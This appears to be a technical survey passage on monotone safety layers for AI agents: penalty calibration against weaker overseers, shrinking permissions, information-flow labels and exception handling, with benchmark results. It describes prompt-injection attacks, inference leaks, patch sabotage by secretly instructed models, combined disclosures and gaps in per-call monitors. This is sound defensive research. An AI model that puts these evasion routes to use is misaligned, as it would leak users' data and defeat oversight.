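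The proof fails if U, Δ or the set of options changes with λ. Suppose a warning raises λ from 1 to 1.1 and also takes the archive offline. Deletion then scores 3.4 and asking the user scores 3, so the layer deletes files that it would otherwise have archived. Similarly, if the model that supplies the usefulness scores receives the warning and raises U for deletion from 10 to 25, deletion scores 7 at λ = 3, more than asking the user does.

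The guarantee also covers only the estimated harm. If the estimate for deletion is 0.5 instead of 6, perhaps because the estimator treats the files as backed up when they are not, the layer keeps choosing deletion until λ reaches 14. Errors that put the actions in the wrong order are worse. Suppose the archive is open to the public and archiving actually has a harm of 8. Raising λ from 0 to 1 then replaces an action with harm 6 with one with harm 8, even though the estimated harm falls.

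### Setting the penalty from past failures

The right size of λ is hard to choose in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it during use. A strong model proposes actions and rates their usefulness, and several weaker models, the overseers, score each action. The penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a safe default, such as doing nothing. After each round,

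new λ = old λ + η(loss − α),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss that the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of the steps.

Let λ* be a value at which the layer always takes the default, and let λ₀ be the starting value. If the default never causes a loss and λ₀ is at most λ* + η, the average loss after T rounds is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T.

With α = 0.05, η = 0.3, λ* = 3 and λ₀ = 0, the bound after 300 rounds is about 8.7 per cent. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses.

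The proof about Δ applies within a single round because the layer collects the actions and scores before it applies λ. But Δ here measures distance from the default in either direction, so an action that every overseer considers safer than the default gets the same penalty as one they consider more dangerous by the same amount.

λ can also fall from one round to the next. With these values of α and η, a full loss raises λ by 0.285 and a round without loss lowers it by 0.015, so 19 rounds without loss cancel the increase from one full loss. An outside warning could add to λ, but if it prevented a loss now, λ would be lower in the next round than if the loss had occurred. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a limit on the average rate of failure is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

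The method was tested on 300 real software bugs, with three candidate patches for each. Half the time, on average, the model was secretly told to put a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch served as the safe default.

| Rule | Patches with a vulnerability (%) | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0 | 29.0 |
| Penalty, with a target of 25 per cent | 21.0 | 19.7 |
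| Penalty, with a target of 5 per cent | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| Always the default | 0.0 | 12.0 |

The strict target kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that thorough patches gained over the default. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the 29.0 per cent includes any vulnerable patch that passed the tests. The loss was smaller in a text-based adventure game, where a target of 10 per cent reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent and the average reward from 54.0 to 49.0.

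### Permissions that only shrink

Most agent software keeps a set S(w) of calls that the agent may make under warning w, rather than ranking actions by power. A restriction-only layer ensures that S(w′) is contained in S(w) whenever w ≤ w′, so any call allowed under the stronger warning is also allowed under the weaker one.

A simple way to achieve this is to let denials override permissions. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language in which a data flow needs a matching permission, and one matching denial is enough to stop it. If warnings appear only in the conditions of denials, a stronger warning can only add denials, so S(w) can only shrink. A permission that depends on a warning breaks this guarantee. For example, if a hospital opens patient records to every doctor during an emergency, the emergency alarm adds permissions.

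The user's stated intent can restrict an agent in the same way. Software works out which permissions the request needs, and the agent receives only those it also holds in general. Agenra allows each effect of a call only if both the user's permissions and a separate list set by the application authorise it. If the user's list allows two emails and the application's list allows one, the agent can send only one. Even a badly misread request therefore cannot give the agent more authority than the application's list allows.

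A misread request can still leave the agent with more authority than the user intended. In one of Agenra's examples, the agent is allowed to send Alice the public parts of a private report once. A rule that only public data may go to Alice would also let it send her unrelated public text, so the application needs another rule that ties the message to the report. Agenra does not infer intent automatically and can enforce only the rules that someone has written.

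Agents that run for months need the same discipline between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) names authority monotonicity as one of five properties that such agents should preserve. It warns that a stored credential can give an agent access long after the user meant that access to end.

### Labels that follow the data

Often an agent needs to be cautious because of the data it has read. An email from a stranger may contain an attacker's instructions, and an agent that has read a salary list may reveal it. A security-label lattice tracks both risks. It is an ordered set of labels in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

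*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that labels data. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

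In the basic version, every message in the agent's conversation has a label, and the conversation's label is the join of them all. Each tool call that the model proposes gets this label. Before the call runs, the software checks two rules: a call with serious consequences must have a trusted label, and a call that sends data must go only to people allowed to read that data. Suppose a stranger's email tells the agent to forward the user's latest message to an attacker. Once the agent has read the email, the conversation is untrusted, so the software blocks it from sending anything, whatever the model proposes.

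Adding untrusted or secret data can only remove calls from the permitted set. This is because added data can never make the join less restrictive, and a call that passes these rules under a more restrictive label also passes under a less restrictive one.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that secret data never flows directly into a place that outsiders can read. This guarantee does not cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's choices. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) exploited such choices in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* by giving an agent a page that mixed real and invented private records and asking it to clean the page up. The entries that the agent declined to delete revealed which records were real. Ruling out every such inference would essentially require the software to forbid all publicly visible actions after the agent has read anything secret,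 which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

The basic version also blocks much legitimate work, since one untrusted message taints the whole conversation. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can have a tool send the variable's contents without reading them itself. For a summary, a second model without tools reads the data and puts its answer in another variable.

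On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, FIDES stopped every attack. With the rules in force, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than the basic version when the model was GPT-4o and 16 per cent more when it was o1. With the rules switched off, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3 per cent.

### When the labels block everything

A label that can only become more restrictive eventually stops the agent from working. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that a label can tighten only a limited number of times. With ten possible readers and two levels of trust, the limit is 11, because each step removes a reader or lowers the trust. After 11 steps, nobody is allowed to receive the data. But a single step can be enough to block the agent's work. In one of their examples, an agent that reads a public web page can no longer write to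 its company's internal database.

An attacker can use a restriction-only layer to take away an agent's permissions, either by sending an email that taints its conversation or by triggering a detector that lowers its cap. The attack is reliable because the directional guarantee prevents any later warning from restoring those permissions. The attacker gains no authority but may stop the agent from doing its job.

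One defence is to limit how much a warning from an unverified source can restrict the agent. If warnings range from 0 to 5, the layer can cap unverified ones at 2, so that the agent can still save its work or ask the user for help. Only a warning from an authenticated operator should be able to stop the agent completely. However, if many agents share the same human reviewers, one false alarm can still overwhelm the reviewers with requests.

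APPA's own defence keeps suspicious material away from the main agent. When the agent needs to read a public bug report, it first starts a temporary copy of itself and fixes the form of the answer, such as a ticket number, a severity from a short list and a component name. The copy becomes tainted when it reads the report. The software returns only an answer in that form and discards the copy's conversation. If the operator has decided to trust such answers, the main agent's label doesn't change.

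That decision matters because the page can still influence the answer. An attacker cannot send instructions through a list of severities. But because APPA checks the form of the answer and not whether it is true, the attacker can make the copy report "low" for a critical bug.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 44 task designs from two benchmarks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, although many runs repeated the same tasks. On the benchmark of office workflows, agents using APPA completed 88 to 90 per cent of tasks. Similar agents with permissive rules completed 90.0 to 92.5 per cent, but 30.0 to 39.5 per cent of attacks on them succeeded. On the other benchmark, agents using APPA completed 64.2 to 76.7 per cent of tasks.

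Much of this performance depends on the ways the agent can recover from a refusal. For one model, removing the temporary copies reduced the share of office tasks completed from 88 to 56.5 per cent, and removing the software's suggestions for clearing a refusal reduced it to 35.0 per cent. No attack succeeded in either case.

### Exceptions and who grants them

Every practical system also needs a way to relax restrictions, and each exception weakens the guarantee if a stronger warning can make it more permissive. Suppose the layer refuses a payment under a mild warning, but under a strong warning sends it to a human reviewer, who sometimes approves it. The payment is then more likely to go through under the strong warning than under the mild one. The reviewer should not be able to approve anything under a strong warning that the layer would refuse under a weaker one.

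In APPA, an approved exception applies to a single call and leaves the label unchanged. The software shows the exact call to an approver, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Each approver has a written limit on what it may allow. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the agent's model cannot forge an approval or exceed the approver's limit, even if an attacker controls everything the model reads. The proof does not cover an approver's bad judgement within that limit.

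FIDES can make exceptions for answers that carry little information. A yes-or-no answer from untrusted text gives an attacker only one bit of influence, so an operator may decide to trust it. The operator has to account for repeated answers, because 20 of them can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

Shim and colleagues let a model judge exceptions but not decide when to check. They first attacked a defence that consisted of a prompt telling the agent to get consent before answering any request for private information. An attacker asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent did not treat this as a request for information, so it never sought consent. Their three attacks obtained 43.8 to 75.6 per cent of the private items. Their system, FlowSeal, intercepts every call that writes or shares data, whether or not the agent has detected a risk. A separate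 model call, isolated from the conversation, then compares the outgoing text with the protected records.

FlowSeal let through between 0 and 3.3 per cent of private items. On harmless tasks, the agent scored 72.4 per cent with FlowSeal and 75.9 per cent with the best of the other defences. Leaks remain possible because FlowSeal's comparison still depends on a model.

*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the task and its rules into a structured record, from which ordinary code builds a graph of data and actions. A solver then checks whether any protected data could reach a forbidden destination. If FAVA rejects an action, adding labels or suspicious data to the graph can never make it approve that action. This guarantee explicitly excludes favourable facts such as "the tests have passed" and trusted tools that remove secrets, because these are meant to permit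 more actions. It also does not cover mistakes the language model makes when reading the task.

FAVA's results show how a high score can hide a high cost:

| Test set | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ActPlane, traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 |

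Overall, FAVA made the right decision in 90.5 per cent of cases. Its perfect results on the last two sets suggest that it can do much better when the cases are already structured or labelled. But on the first two sets together it was right in 500 of 576 cases, and a program that refused everything would have been right in 504. FAVA refuses any case it considers sensitive or ambiguous, even if the solver finds no violation, so a buyer should ask how many harmless tasks a layer allows.

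### Authority that runs out

Removing a permission can have unexpected effects when permissions have a limited number of uses. Suppose an agent's first permission allows one deletion of either file A or file B, and its second allows one deletion of A. For each call, the software uses the first permission that fits. If the agent deletes A, that uses up the first permission, and a later attempt to delete B fails.

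Now suppose a warning narrows the first permission to file B alone. Deleting A then uses the second permission and leaves the first for B, so narrowing the permission lets the agent delete B after A. This reverses an example from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, who start with the narrow permission and show that widening it can block a legitimate series of calls while allowing a forbidden one.

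They prove that raising a limit, or adding a permission at the end of the list, preserves every series of calls that was possible before. Lowering a limit or removing the last permission before a task starts can therefore only take possibilities away. For other changes, their software searches for a proof that every old series still works. In a test of 51 changes, it certified all 21 that preserved the old series and none of the other 30. The proofs assume that calls run one at a time and that outside services return the same results under both sets of permissions. A designer can run the same check in reverse to confirm that every series of calls possible under the warning was already possible without it.

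Even then, a refusal can leave the agent with authority to use later. Suppose an agent may send one email and proposes a harmless reply, followed by a message to a stranger. Without a warning, the reply uses up the limit and the second message fails. If a warning blocks the reply, the message to the stranger goes through. The agent could have sent that message without the warning by proposing it first, so the warning has not added to what the agent can do, but it has made the same proposals lead to a worse result. Counting refused attempts towards the limit prevents this, although the agent then uses up its limit on emails it never sent.

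### Permitted steps that combine into a violation

A layer that checks one call at a time can also miss harm caused by several calls together. Suppose a patient lets an agent share her postcode with one clinic and her date of birth with another. If the agent sends both to the same clinic in separate messages, each message may pass its check, but the two together identify her.

In a live test by Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026, *Local Allow, Global Deny*), an agent with an open-weight model combined permitted disclosures into one that exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each call fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference. A guard that tracked what the agent had already disclosed stopped every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of failure tested, but this was the model's own behaviour, not enforced by a guard.

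They also describe a violation that no record of a single run can reveal. A scheduling assistant is allowed to tell others when its user is free, but not why she is busy. Suppose she is free at ten and at two. The assistant offers ten o'clock if her morning appointment is an ordinary meeting, and two o'clock if it is a confidential job interview. Both offers are true and permitted, but the choice between them depends on why she is busy.

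Pandey and colleagues consider the rule that two runs with the same permitted information must lead to the same disclosure. They prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this rule. A violation involves two runs, so any run examined alone is compliant, and flagging it would be a false alarm. None of the six guards they surveyed compares runs.

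Tightening the permissions for each call does not solve this problem, because the leak may use only calls that remain permitted at every warning level short of a complete stop. The layer could block all messages after the assistant has read the reason for an appointment, but this would also block many harmless ones. Alternatively, it could run the assistant twice, once with the real reason and once with an invented one, and compare the times the assistant offers. If the assistant chooses partly at random, the layer would need many runs with each reason and could still only estimate whether the real reason affects the choice.
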